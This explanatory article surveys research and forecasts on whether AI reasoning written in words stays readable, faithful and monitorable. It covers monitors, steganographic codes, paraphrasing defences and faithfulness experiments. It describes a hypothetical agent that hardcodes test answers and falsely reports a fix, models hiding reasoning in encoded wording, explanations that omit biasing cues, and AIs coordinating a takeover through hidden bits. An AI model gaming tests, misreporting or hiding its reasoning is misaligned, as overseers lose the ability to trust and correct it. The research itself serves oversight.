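# Forecasts about whether AI reasoning in words stays readable, faithful and monitorable

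## What the forecasts are about

Some AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer a question or take an action. Developers read that text, or have software read it, for signs that a system is cheating, deceiving its users or pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Since 2021, researchers have forecast how long this will remain possible. Some expect AI systems to keep reasoning in words people can follow. Others expect training or new designs to lead systems to reason in codes people can't read, or without text at all. The question became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor.

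### From predicting words to reasoning in them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs. The model learns language in pretraining, when developers adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well across enormous quantities of human writing.

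A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer or action. A model that answers at once has to do all its calculating before the first token of the answer. In the early 2020s, researchers found that models did much better at arithmetic and logic puzzles if they wrote down intermediate steps first. They called this technique "scratchpad" or "chain of thought", and the second became the usual name.

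A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long CoT before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. In the simplest form of this training, only the final answer is scored, not the CoT. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint position paper by researchers from several developers and institutes, compares the CoT to the model's internal signals because training shapes both only through their contribution to the final answer. This is useful because the CoT may still reveal an intention to cheat. An answer that reveals one may lower the model's reward, so training tends to remove such admissions from answers, but the CoT is not penalized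 for them.

That is the opening for a monitor, meaning a person or second model that reads the CoT, the actions or both, and flags misbehaviour.

### Why the text can carry real reasoning

The main argument that the chain of thought contributes to a model's reasoning comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, called activations, from the layer below, transforms them and passes them up. While it processes one token, the model can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but never what higher layers computed. Information therefore moves up the stack and forward along the text. It can get from a higher layer back to a lower one only when the model writes a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next run.

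Suppose a model with 60 layers has to square a number, divide the result by a large fixed number and keep the remainder, and do this 200 times, starting each round with the previous remainder. It would run out of layers long before the last round. Making each layer larger wouldn't fix this, because size helps with work that can be done in parallel, and these rounds have to be done in order. A model that writes down each remainder and reads it back in can do as many rounds as the task requires, because the text serves as working memory, as paper does for a person doing long division.

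Theorists have proved versions of this. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, without a CoT, transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of constant depth can handle. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T gates can solve. In the accompanying experiments, a CoT sharply raised accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring, especially in models with few layers. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a CoT adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but a good deal if it grows in proportion to the input length. These results are about how difficulty scales as inputs grow, so they don't establish whether a given model needs a CoT for a given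 piece of sabotage.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) comes closer to actual models. Opaque serial depth is the number of sequential computing steps a model can take without writing anything a person can read. To bound it, the three Google DeepMind researchers break a network into elementary operations on at most two numbers each and find the longest path through them. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added in parallel before their sums are combined. These operations are so small that a single layer uses many of them. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text adds 20 steps, and the total at the maximum length is 11,662, so a long text gives a standard transformer very little extra room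 for hidden sequential work. It gives a recurrent network much more, because such a network passes its internal state directly from one token to the next and its depth grows in proportion to T.

Korbak and colleagues base their argument on an "externalized reasoning property", which has two parts. The first is that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, which follows from their architecture. The second is that humans can, by default, understand what the chain of thought contains. This is an empirical observation. Models learn language from human writing and so tend to use words as humans do, but no theorem prevents them from giving words unrelated meanings, such as using "apple" to mean 17.

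Even if both halves hold, a monitor can miss some reasoning, because many tasks are easy enough for a model to do without writing its reasoning out. As no-CoT capability (what a model can do without writing any chain of thought) rises, fewer tasks require written reasoning. Models often write out their reasoning when they don't need to, which can help a monitor, but this habit is a weaker guarantee than necessity would be. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms need long reasoning, though they think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

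### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Forecasters use three words for the quality of a CoT, and a good many disagreements come from mixing them up.

Legibility is how easily a person can read and follow the chain of thought (CoT). Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade legibility from 0, for gibberish or the wrong language, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. A confused or uninformative CoT can still get a 4. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer.

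Faithfulness is how closely a model's chain of thought (CoT) reflects the process that produced its answer. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning and compare it with the CoT. Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify a given property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating, from the material it has access to, so it always depends on both the monitor and the material.

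In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent to repair a date-handling function so that it passes 40 tests. The agent can't find the fault, so it writes code that recognises the 40 test inputs and returns the expected answers.

Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug and instead returns the outputs the tests expect. If its chain of thought (CoT) reads "I can't fix this, so I'll return whatever the tests expect", it is readable, faithful and monitorable. If it reads "The fault was in the leap-year rule and I have corrected it", it is readable but false. A monitor that sees only the CoT will miss the cheat, but one that also sees the code may well catch it, so the behaviour can remain monitorable when the CoT is unfaithful. An honest CoT might also be shortened to something like "tst vals to lut, ret, skip fix", which a person can't follow but a second model used to such shorthand flags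 at once. Monitoring can fail even when the CoT is readable and faithful. For example, the agent might truthfully describe its trick as "a lookup layer for known inputs" somewhere in thirty pages of technical detail, and a weak monitor might take it for a normal design choice.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which these two properties diverged in real models. In one, a model looked for security holes in code. The researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with the step of identifying a vulnerability, and suppressed that pattern. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns, which is some evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code,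 the CoT, the answer and the correct answer, graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time. Always choosing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time.

In the other experiment, the model received a false cue that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A monitor correctly identified whether the cue had swayed the model's answer in all 22 test cases. But a rule that looked only at the final answer would have done equally well, and seven attempts to find the mechanism inside the model failed, so the monitor's perfect score is no evidence that the CoT was faithful.

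The samples are small, and the effect on the verdicts is borderline (p = 0.051). Judging whether a security analysis is technically correct also differs from spotting a cheat, and is probably harder. The distinction follows from the definitions and doesn't depend on these results, but the experiments make it harder to dismiss as purely philosophical.

### Four routes to failure

Reading a model's reasoning could stop working as a way to monitor it if the text omits the real reasons. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes one form of this, post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model reaches its answer before the chain of thought or early in it, and the rest of the text works back from that answer. The paper attributes this to training that rewards correct answers without rewarding the model for basing them on the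 text. The coding agent's story about leap years shows how little evidence of an omission the text can contain.

The language of the chain of thought (CoT) may also drift. Pretraining ties a model's words to human usage, but reinforcement learning on results alone does not, and Korbak and colleagues worry that much more of it could move the CoT away from readable English. Davies and Bearman (2026) observe in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that anyone who inspects the text will notice the drift, though its extent is difficult to judge without a dedicated measure.

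Steganography is worse for a monitor, because the text looks normal but carries a second meaning. A model might encode digits in its punctuation or spacing, or use harmless-looking words to stand for arithmetic operations. Encoded reasoning is the general term for reasoning in text whose real content a reader cannot see, whether because of drift or steganography. The suspected cause of steganography is optimisation pressure on the CoT, meaning any training signal that directly or indirectly rewards or punishes what the CoT says. Penalising a model for writing about cheating is direct pressure. Indirect pressure can arise when human raters see the CoT and it influences their ratings, or because the same weights produce the CoT and the answer, so training the answer to look good can also change the CoT. A model would also need some control over its CoT to hide anything on purpose. CoT controllability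 is how often a model can shape its chain of thought as instructed while still doing the task. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes tests with instructions such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain keywords. Low controllability is reassuring, but OpenAI cautions that it does not guarantee monitorability, which other mechanisms could still erode.

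Models can also do multi-step reasoning in their activations without ever turning it into text. This is latent reasoning, which forecasters often call neuralese. A mild form needs no new design, because a model can write filler text while it reasons in its activations. Stronger forms change the architecture. A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, passes activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Other designs feed the final activations back in as input instead of a token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) investigates whether deeper looping lowers monitorability, and notes that few openly available looped models reason well enough to study. Some oversight would still be possible without readable text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) lists substitutes, such as classifiers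 that work on activations and decoders that turn internal states into words, but leaves open whether they recover what the text provided.

Liu and colleagues offer a way to tell some of these failures apart. They measure how probable the model's answer is given its own CoT, then interfere with the CoT and measure again. If the answer is just as probable with no CoT, the text was unnecessary and probably a rationalisation. If a faithful paraphrase makes the answer much less probable, the exact wording was carrying something. If an equally long CoT from an unrelated task serves just as well, the model was using the extra computing time and ignoring the content. The score for the first test is

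(log p₁ − log p₂) / −(log p₁ + log p₂),

where p₁ is the probability of the answer with the CoT and p₂ the probability without it. A fall from 0.90 to 0.01 gives about 0.96, and no change gives zero. The researchers checked these scores on versions of a small model that they had deliberately trained to have each fault. That is a fair test of whether the method detects crude faults of a known kind, and a weak one of whether it would detect subtle faults in a leading model.

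Monitoring can also fail when the CoT is readable and faithful. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring requires five conditions. The CoT must be readable, faithful and necessary for complex reasoning, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the CoT must add something to watching the model's actions alone.

### What makes a forecast scorable

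In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published a short brief on CoT monitoring. The Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) states that the value of monitoring "will likely continue to hold in the near future", because standard architectures cannot reason at length without a CoT. This forecast is sensible, but it cannot be judged right or wrong because it gives no date and no measure of value.

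A scorable forecast specifies a property, a date, a class of models, a threshold and the condition it depends on. A hypothetical example is that on 31 December 2027 the most capable public model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will average at least 3 on the 0-to-4 legibility scale on hard problems it solves, provided its developer has not trained it on the content of its chain of thought.

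A forecast should name the property it predicts, because a good legibility score doesn't show that a prediction about faithfulness was right. Li and colleagues propose that every claim about CoT oversight include a short statement of the property, the material examined, and which links between computation, text and monitor the researchers tested and which they assumed. Forecasters could use the same format. They should name the material because companies sometimes release a summary instead of the raw CoT, and a summary can omit hesitations and reversals that would be useful to a monitor. A forecast of monitorability should also name the monitor and the baseline it has to beat.

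Some research prototypes already reason in activations, so the forecast that "some AI will reason in activations" has already come true. But Davies and Bearman, writing in November 2026, knew of no confirmed case of a leading model built to reason entirely this way.

Thresholds are the hardest part to define. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows what level of monitorability is enough for safety, and developers mostly run private tests that outsiders cannot compare. Architecture is easier to define. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the depth measure that anyone with the design, the training recipe and the deployment plan can determine before training begins. The measure counts text as readable if the model learned to produce it from human-understandable material and nobody has since added other kinds of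 output or turned the tokens into a code for something else. This definition is precise, but reinforcement learning could reduce the CoT to gibberish without changing the score.

Even a depth figure can depend heavily on a definition. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma? (2026)* concerns a model that produces text through a series of intermediate drafts. The model's depth bound is 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the drafts count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable.

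Nearly all forecasts in this field are conditional on what developers decide to do, such as whether they penalise the CoT or switch to a looped design. If the condition fails, the forecast is void rather than wrong, so scoring it requires finding out whether the condition held. Outsiders can rarely do that without the raw CoTs and some details of the architecture. Davies and Bearman put access to both at the top of their list of things developers should disclose.

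## 2021 to 2024: the first predictions

The first prominent reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, appeared in September 2024. Earlier forecasters had to argue from how training works or from experiments on ordinary chat models, and few had expected readable reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the 2025 position paper, Korbak recalls that in the early days of deep learning researchers expected agents to reason in "high dimensional vector spaces", where an overseer could judge them only by their behaviour. He says it was "very far from clear" that general-purpose agents would come to reason in natural language.

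### Proposals to make models think aloud

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI, announced its Visible Thoughts Project. Its hypothesis was that language models "can be made more understandable" by training them "to produce visible thoughts". MIRI (2021) wanted to try this on text adventure games, in which a player types what a character does and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Human authors would write the games and note what they were thinking at every step, such as where the plot's tension lay. A game of 1,000 steps would contain about 300,000 words, mostly thoughts, and take a skilled author two months. MIRI guessed that it would need about a hundred games and budgeted $1.2 million.

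MIRI planned to train a model in two modes. One would write the next thought from the story so far, and the other would write the next passage from the story and that thought. MIRI hoped that an untrained reader of the thoughts could predict where the story was going, and that editing a thought would change the story in a controllable way. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, said he didn't "have much hope in plans such as these" but wanted the evidence anyway. MIRI set no date for success, but guessed that GPT-4 or some later system might be able to use the dataset if GPT-3 couldn't. It shut the project down in May 2024.

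By then models were writing out intermediate steps without any such dataset. *How AI is learning to think in secret* traces the technique to anonymous posts about GPT-3 on the forum 4chan in late 2020. Asking for the steps was much cheaper than MIRI's plan, but MIRI's training would have kept the model's thoughts in human language, because the model would have learned each thought by imitating a human one. Training that scores only the final answer does not constrain the text in this way.

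On 3 August 2022, Tamera Lanham, an engineer who had moved into AI safety research, posted "Externalized reasoning oversight", which proposed overseeing models through their written reasoning. Lanham wrote that the agenda, if it succeeded, "could defeat deception, power-seeking, and other forms of disapproved reasoning". To succeed, researchers would have to find tests of whether the written reasoning was responsible for the answer, build models that passed those tests, and then oversee what the models wrote. Lanham suggested giving models fewer layers, so that they would have to rely more on the text, and training a model against an adversary that tries to read the answer from its activations while it is still reasoning.

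In one of the earliest hopeful proposals, Lanham suggested that once overseers trusted a model's CoT, they could block actions whose reasoning they disapproved of. They could also train the model on human approval of its reasoning, but Lanham warned that this could push the model to obfuscate, perhaps through steganography.

Commenters on the post raised other problems. One argued that training on correct conclusions alone would already cause drift, because a model would do better by packing more meaning into each token than people do. Another expected models with no human-readable steps to win in the long run, but thought that fields such as maths and programming, where people already write their reasoning down, might be economically important enough to save the approach.

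Another objection was that even an honest CoT might not reveal a danger. An AI could do enormous harm as a side effect of some large project without ever thinking about people, so an overseer would find no bad intention to flag. Lanham replied that the proposal was aimed at reasoning overseers would disapprove of and that other dangers would remain. That seems right, and it means that AI could still be dangerous even if forecasts of faithful reasoning came true.

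### Hidden codes and the paraphrasing defence

In October 2023, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) explored the worry about steganography experimentally in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*. They argued that encoded reasoning "becomes more likely to appear naturally" as language models get stronger, but gave no date or probability. Citing Ray (2022) and Gwern (2023), they argued that training usually rewards correct answers but may penalise some of the steps that lead to them for being too long or not what the user expects. A model that hides those steps in its choice of words avoids the penalty and keeps the reward.

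Roger and Greenblatt, both at the safety organisation Redwood Research, fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer political questions in whatever way would please the user. The user's biography gave only a birth year, an age, and whether the user had liked the president elected when they were that age. To work out the user's politics, the model first had to work out the election year. Models could do this reliably only if they wrote out the steps before answering. They then assigned a harmless opening sentence to each of the 18 possible election years, such as "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" for 1972, and trained the model on 2,000 examples that opened with the right sentence.

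Models trained on this code beat the ones that answered directly. Models trained to open with one of the same 18 sentences at random did not, so the gain came from the information in the choice of sentence rather than the extra words. However, in two of six training runs the model never learned to use the code accurately. More importantly, the researchers designed the code and taught it by example, so the experiment shows that a model can reason through a code it is given, but not whether ordinary training would ever lead a model to invent one.

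Roger and Greenblatt were frank about this. They thought encoded reasoning "might be very hard to learn", because it hardly ever appears in pretraining text. They also cited 2023 experiments in which rewording a model's reasoning on maths and logic problems made little difference to its answers, which suggests that the models of the day weren't hiding anything in the wording. (Those experiments also found, according to *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, that models sometimes ignore their written reasoning altogether.)

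The same observation suggests a defence. If the hidden content is in the exact wording, a weaker, trusted model can scramble it by rewriting the text with the same meaning. To measure how well this works, Roger and Greenblatt set up a game. An encoder answers a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer, a paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoder tries to recover the string. GPT-4 grades the answers before and after paraphrasing to check that neither step ruins them, since training would eliminate a code that did and a paraphraser that did would be useless. The researchers built the strongest encoders they could, using programs and extra model calls that a model reasoning on its own wouldn't have.

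If the string has n bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly with frequency f, they estimate the number of bits that get through as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

If a 30-bit string is recovered exactly one time in ten, the estimate is about 2.5 bits. This can be too low because it treats every imperfect recovery as a total loss, but two other methods gave similar results.

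The best paraphraser was GPT-3.5-Turbo when it could also see the question and was told to keep only what was relevant to answering it. None of the encoding schemes got more than 3 bits per kilobyte past it on average, enough to pick one of eight options in about every thousand characters.

How many hidden bits are tolerable depends on the danger. The companion post *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning* considers an AI that can hide 2 bits per kilobyte and read 100 kilobytes at a time. It never sees more than 200 hidden bits at once, which is too few to explain a complicated software vulnerability. But a single bit might be enough for several AIs to agree on when to attempt a sudden takeover, and paraphrasing can't rule out that one bit gets through. Paraphrasing also has trouble with content that a weaker model can't safely change. For example, a large prime number in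 cryptographic code may look suspicious, but the paraphraser may be unable to produce another one.

Paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5-Turbo added about 5% to the cost at the time, and about 50% to the waiting time. A more serious weakness is that the method assumes the paraphraser is added only after the stronger model has finished training. If the paraphraser is in place during training, the model may learn codes that survive it. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, reports that Mathew and colleagues later got two models to pass messages through a paraphraser after enough training against it. He suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only at deployment. If the model performs just as well on paraphrased reasoning, it probably wasn't relying on a code.

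### Hopes and doubts in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought the first systems of roughly human ability would probably still reason in text that people could read, which would help in aligning them, but that their superintelligent successors might work quite differently.

When OpenAI released o1 that September, it hid the raw CoT from users, citing monitoring and competitive advantage among its reasons. It wanted to be able to read the CoT for signs that the model was manipulating someone. OpenAI reasoned that this required the model to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company would not train policy compliance or user preferences into the CoT. OpenAI assumed, rather than predicted, that the CoT would be faithful and legible, so the statement is better read as a policy and a hope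 than as a forecast.

In the same month Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, remarked that you could tell reinforcement learning had been done properly when models stopped using English in their chains of thought. This is consistent with OpenAI's policy. Leaving the CoT unpenalised removes a motive for hiding things, but it also leaves nothing to keep the text in English. A developer could try to prevent drift by rewarding readable English, but that would put optimisation pressure on the CoT.

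Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, proposed a way around this in late 2024. As Schulz describes it, one model (the "mind") reads the question and writes the CoT, a frozen paraphraser rewrites that text in several ways, and another model (the "mask") reads the question and one of the rewritten versions and gives the answer. Training updates the mind and the mask according to how good the answer is. Since they don't share weights, pressure on the mask to sound agreeable can't directly affect the mind's reasoning. The paraphraser sits between them and stays frozen because they could otherwise develop a private language. The proposal is evidence of what Kokotajlo was worried about, but it isn't a forecast about models built in the usual way.

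### Why training might move models away from English

Karpathy's remark rests on the fact that reinforcement learning on results doesn't reward English as such. *Linguistic imperialism in AI* says of a model trained this way that "there is no reason why it should choose English". But a model that starts in English might keep using it if training doesn't push it toward anything else.

The language in a chain of thought could drift away from ordinary usage by accident. Training constantly changes a model's habits, and nothing removes a strange use of a word if it doesn't make the answers worse. *How AI is learning to think in secret* compares this with drift in human languages. The Old English *gesælig*, roughly "blessed", became "silly" over about a thousand years. Human languages change slowly because listeners have to understand speakers at every stage, whereas the reward in training doesn't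 depend on whether a human can understand the chain of thought.

The comparison is a little too strong, because the text has one reader, the model itself, and a word the model can no longer interpret is of no use to it. But the same training changes both how the model writes and how it reads, so the two can change together, and much faster than a human language changes among its speakers.

Cost is the stronger pressure. Long chains of thought are expensive and slow, so developers have reason to penalise length. Schulz expects this to favour increasingly compressed text, until people can't reconstruct the meaning. He also describes a case in which a model reasons with concepts no human has, an idea he traces to the researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Its text might then be hard to follow even without any code or drift, as advanced mathematics is for a layperson. Schulz expects this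 only in very capable models.

Developers might eventually give up text altogether for the sake of efficiency. When a model writes a token, it reduces an activation vector of several thousand numbers to one entry in a vocabulary, losing most of the information. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledged in a 2023 companion post that if reasoning in such vectors became vastly more powerful than reasoning in text, sticking with text would become a bigger disadvantage and defences against steganography would become less relevant. Researchers began publishing small prototypes of models that reason in vectors in December 2024.

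### Why the language might hold

Those who expected models to keep reasoning in English could argue that pretraining gives them enormous practice at reasoning in human language, and that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does. To use a private code, a model must both write it and read it. A model that does neither will hardly ever happen to do both together, so training will have almost nothing to reward. Roger and Greenblatt replied with the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that surpassed the human players it had learned from, which shows that reinforcement learning can discover behaviour missing from human examples. However, AlphaGo could improve a little at a time. The two sides probably disagreed mainly about whether a private language could also develop gradually, with each small step rewarded or at least harmless.

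Developers also often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's choices become less probable under the original model (a KL divergence penalty). For a token that the trained model always picks in some situation, the penalty is proportional to log(1/p), where p is the probability the original model gave it. If the model replaces an ordinary word with an invented one that had p = 0.001, the penalty is about 6.9 units. If it always picks the same one of two synonyms that were equally likely before, the penalty is about 0.7. The method therefore penalizes an invented language fairly strongly and a code made of synonyms only weakly, which is why Schulz worries that it could encourage steganography while preventing visible drift.

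Schulz mentions another factor that could slow a model's move to a private language. The model's final answer has to be understandable to earn a reward, so it can't abandon human language and would have to maintain the private language as well.

*The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay written after reasoning models had arrived, adds that people solving hard problems hardly ever invent a language to do it. They add notation to the language they have, as the inventors of calculus did. Lojban, a language designed to be unambiguous, has played no part in important discoveries. The essay also observes that good human essays are much denser than a typical chain of thought, so a model could become much more concise before English limited it.

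Critics of the essay replied that a person has to work to learn a new language, whereas training changes how a model uses every token as a side effect. They also thought the essay addressed the wrong prediction. Languages drift apart gradually, and a model could become hard to read without inventing anything, just as hurried personal notes are hard for others to read. The argument about invention makes a sudden switch to an alien code look unlikely, but it is much weaker against a slow build-up of jargon.

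### Which forecasts could be scored

None of the forecasts described here from 2021 to 2024 included a probability or a date by which it could be proved wrong. Most were conditional, and their conditions differed a good deal.

| Forecast | Condition | What a scorer would need |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2021: visible thoughts can make models more understandable | Developers train on human-written thoughts | A date, and how well readers must predict the story |
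| Lanham, 2022: overseers could defeat deceptive reasoning | The text is authentic and overseers can judge it | An agreed test of authenticity and a catch rate |
| Lanham, 2022: models could obfuscate | Developers train on approval of the reasoning | An amount of training and a measure of obfuscation |
| Roger and Greenblatt, 2023: encoded reasoning becomes more likely | Models get stronger | A date and a rate |
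| Aschenbrenner, 2024: early human-level systems reason readably | Such systems descend from current ones | A test of "human-level" and a legibility score |
| OpenAI, 2024: the hidden CoT offers a chance to monitor | The text is faithful, legible and free of policy training | A date, a monitor and a baseline |
| Karpathy, 2024: models stop reasoning in English | Reinforcement learning goes properly | A separate test of "properly" |

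Lanham's warning about training on approval is the easiest to test, because researchers can create the condition in a small model instead of waiting for a developer to do it by accident. Karpathy's remark is the hardest to test, because if models keep reasoning in English, a defender can always say that the reinforcement learning wasn't good enough yet. The remark was offhand, and it would be unfair to treat it as a considered forecast, but people who cite it as one should say what would count against it.

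Roger and Greenblatt came closest to an unconditional prediction, since hardly anyone doubted that models would get stronger. But "more likely" is still a very weak claim, because a rise from one case in a million to two would satisfy it. They could have used their own method to make it precise, for example by predicting that by the end of 2025, paraphrasing the chain of thought without changing its meaning would lower the best public model's accuracy on hard maths problems by at least five percentage points. Even this test would need a control, because a weak paraphraser can also damage honest reasoning. In their tests, even the best paraphraser slightly lowered the quality of answers that contained no hidden message.

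## 2023 to 2026: explanations that leave out real reasons

Lanham's 2022 plan to oversee models through their written reasoning could work only if that reasoning produced their answers, and OpenAI assumed that o1's CoT would be faithful. In 2023, researchers began testing whether models' written reasoning was faithful. They repeatedly found that a model can write a clear, sensible explanation that omits something that changed its answer. Whether such omissions make the text useless to a monitor is less clear, and most replies to these studies address that question.

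### The first tests, on chat models of 2023

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and three colleagues took problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult questions for language models, and built a bias into the prompts. Sometimes the worked examples before the question followed a pattern, such as the right answer always being in the same position, and sometimes the user remarked that a particular answer seemed right. The models' answers moved towards the bias. Their explanations gave other reasons for those answers and did not mention the bias, according to the summary in Lanham, Chen and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

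Someone reading only the explanation would not have noticed the omission. Comparing the model's answers to the same question with and without the bias revealed it. Nearly all later studies used this design, because researchers who plant a reason know at least one thing that influenced the answer. But the prompts are meant to mislead, so the results can't show how often ordinary explanations leave things out.

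Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, altered the CoT rather than the prompt. They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters (weights) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 CoTs for each question. The average CoT was four sentences long.

In one test, they cut the CoT off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. If the early answer matches the final one, the remaining sentences probably didn't produce it. Their score is roughly the share of early answers that differ from the final answer, averaged over the cutting points, so zero means the text made no difference to the answer. In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One algebra question asked what share of an imaginary people own at least four televisions, if 30% own a television and 24% of those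 own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model was clearly calculating from the text, because it worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options, and then chose 4.67%.

| Question set | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake added | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
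| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied heavily on its CoT for algebra, where writing it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and hardly at all for school science. On the logic questions, the CoT influenced the answers considerably but raised accuracy by only one point.

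Two further tests were more reassuring. Replacing the CoT with rows of dots of similar length did not improve accuracy, so the model wasn't using the extra computing time for unwritten reasoning. Paraphrasing the CoT also hardly changed accuracy, as Roger and Greenblatt noted when discussing hidden codes.

The finding that worried people most was that, on seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a CoT more often than one with 175 billion did. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the larger model could often get the answer without a CoT. They tested this with addition problems, whose difficulty they could control, and found that reliance on the CoT fell as models got larger and as the problems got easier. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a 2024 follow-up, examined whether the size pattern holds beyond one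 company's models. Its title reflects the objection that such a measure may partly capture how good a model is at the questions.

The CoTs in these 2023 results were a few sentences long, whereas those of reasoning models often run to thousands of tokens. The figures therefore can't be carried over to reasoning models, though the same tests can be run on them.

### The Paris objection

By 2024 many researchers took it for granted that CoTs were untrustworthy. In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) replied that people had misunderstood what the experiments measured. The experiments tested whether a model's answer depends on anything besides its CoT, because researchers could not check the CoT against the model's actual reasoning.

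Whether a CoT is accurate is a separate question from whether the model's answer depends on it. On an easy question, the model may work out the answer before it writes anything, then report its reasoning accurately in the CoT. Damaging the CoT won't change the answer, so the model fails the test of dependence even though its explanation was true. Conversely, a model that writes its reasoning in a steganographic code could depend on its CoT completely and still mislead every reader.

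The post illustrates the first case with a person who is asked which language most people speak in Paris. A machine takes control of the person's voice to say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets go just before the last word of the answer. If the person then says "French", they are being truthful, but the answer counts as unfaithful in the experiment because it doesn't follow from the preceding words.

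This is a strong objection to treating the mistake test as evidence of dishonesty, particularly for questions like those in ARC Easy, which the model got right 96% of the time with no CoT. It is much weaker against Turpin and colleagues' experiment, because there the model wrote its own argument, with no inserted text, for an answer that the bias had led it to. nostalgebraist later acknowledged in a note that the post's account of that paper was confused, but stood by the general conclusion.

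The post also argues that the CoT is useful evidence because the model needs the text as working memory, and the text is a fairly short sequence of human words. It adds that researchers who study activations would be delighted with a method that gave them so much with so little effort, and that they don't abandon their own methods when a model compensates for an intervention. The post predicts real unfaithfulness where training gives a model a reason to hide its reasoning, so it defends reading the CoT as one imperfect source of evidence rather than as a reliable account of the model's reasoning.

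### Planted hints in reasoning models

Reasoning models let researchers test whether training a model to think at length makes it disclose more of the reasons for its answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (January 2025) gave models some easy questions with a black square beside each correct option, then a harder question with a square beside an option that might be wrong. If a model switched to the marked option, its CoT should have mentioned the square. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ordinary chat models, mentioned it 3% of the time. The rates for reasoning models were higher, at 17% for one based on Qwen, 25% for DeepSeek's and 35% for Google's Gemini. Results were similar with a white square, which was less likely to have appeared in the models' training data.

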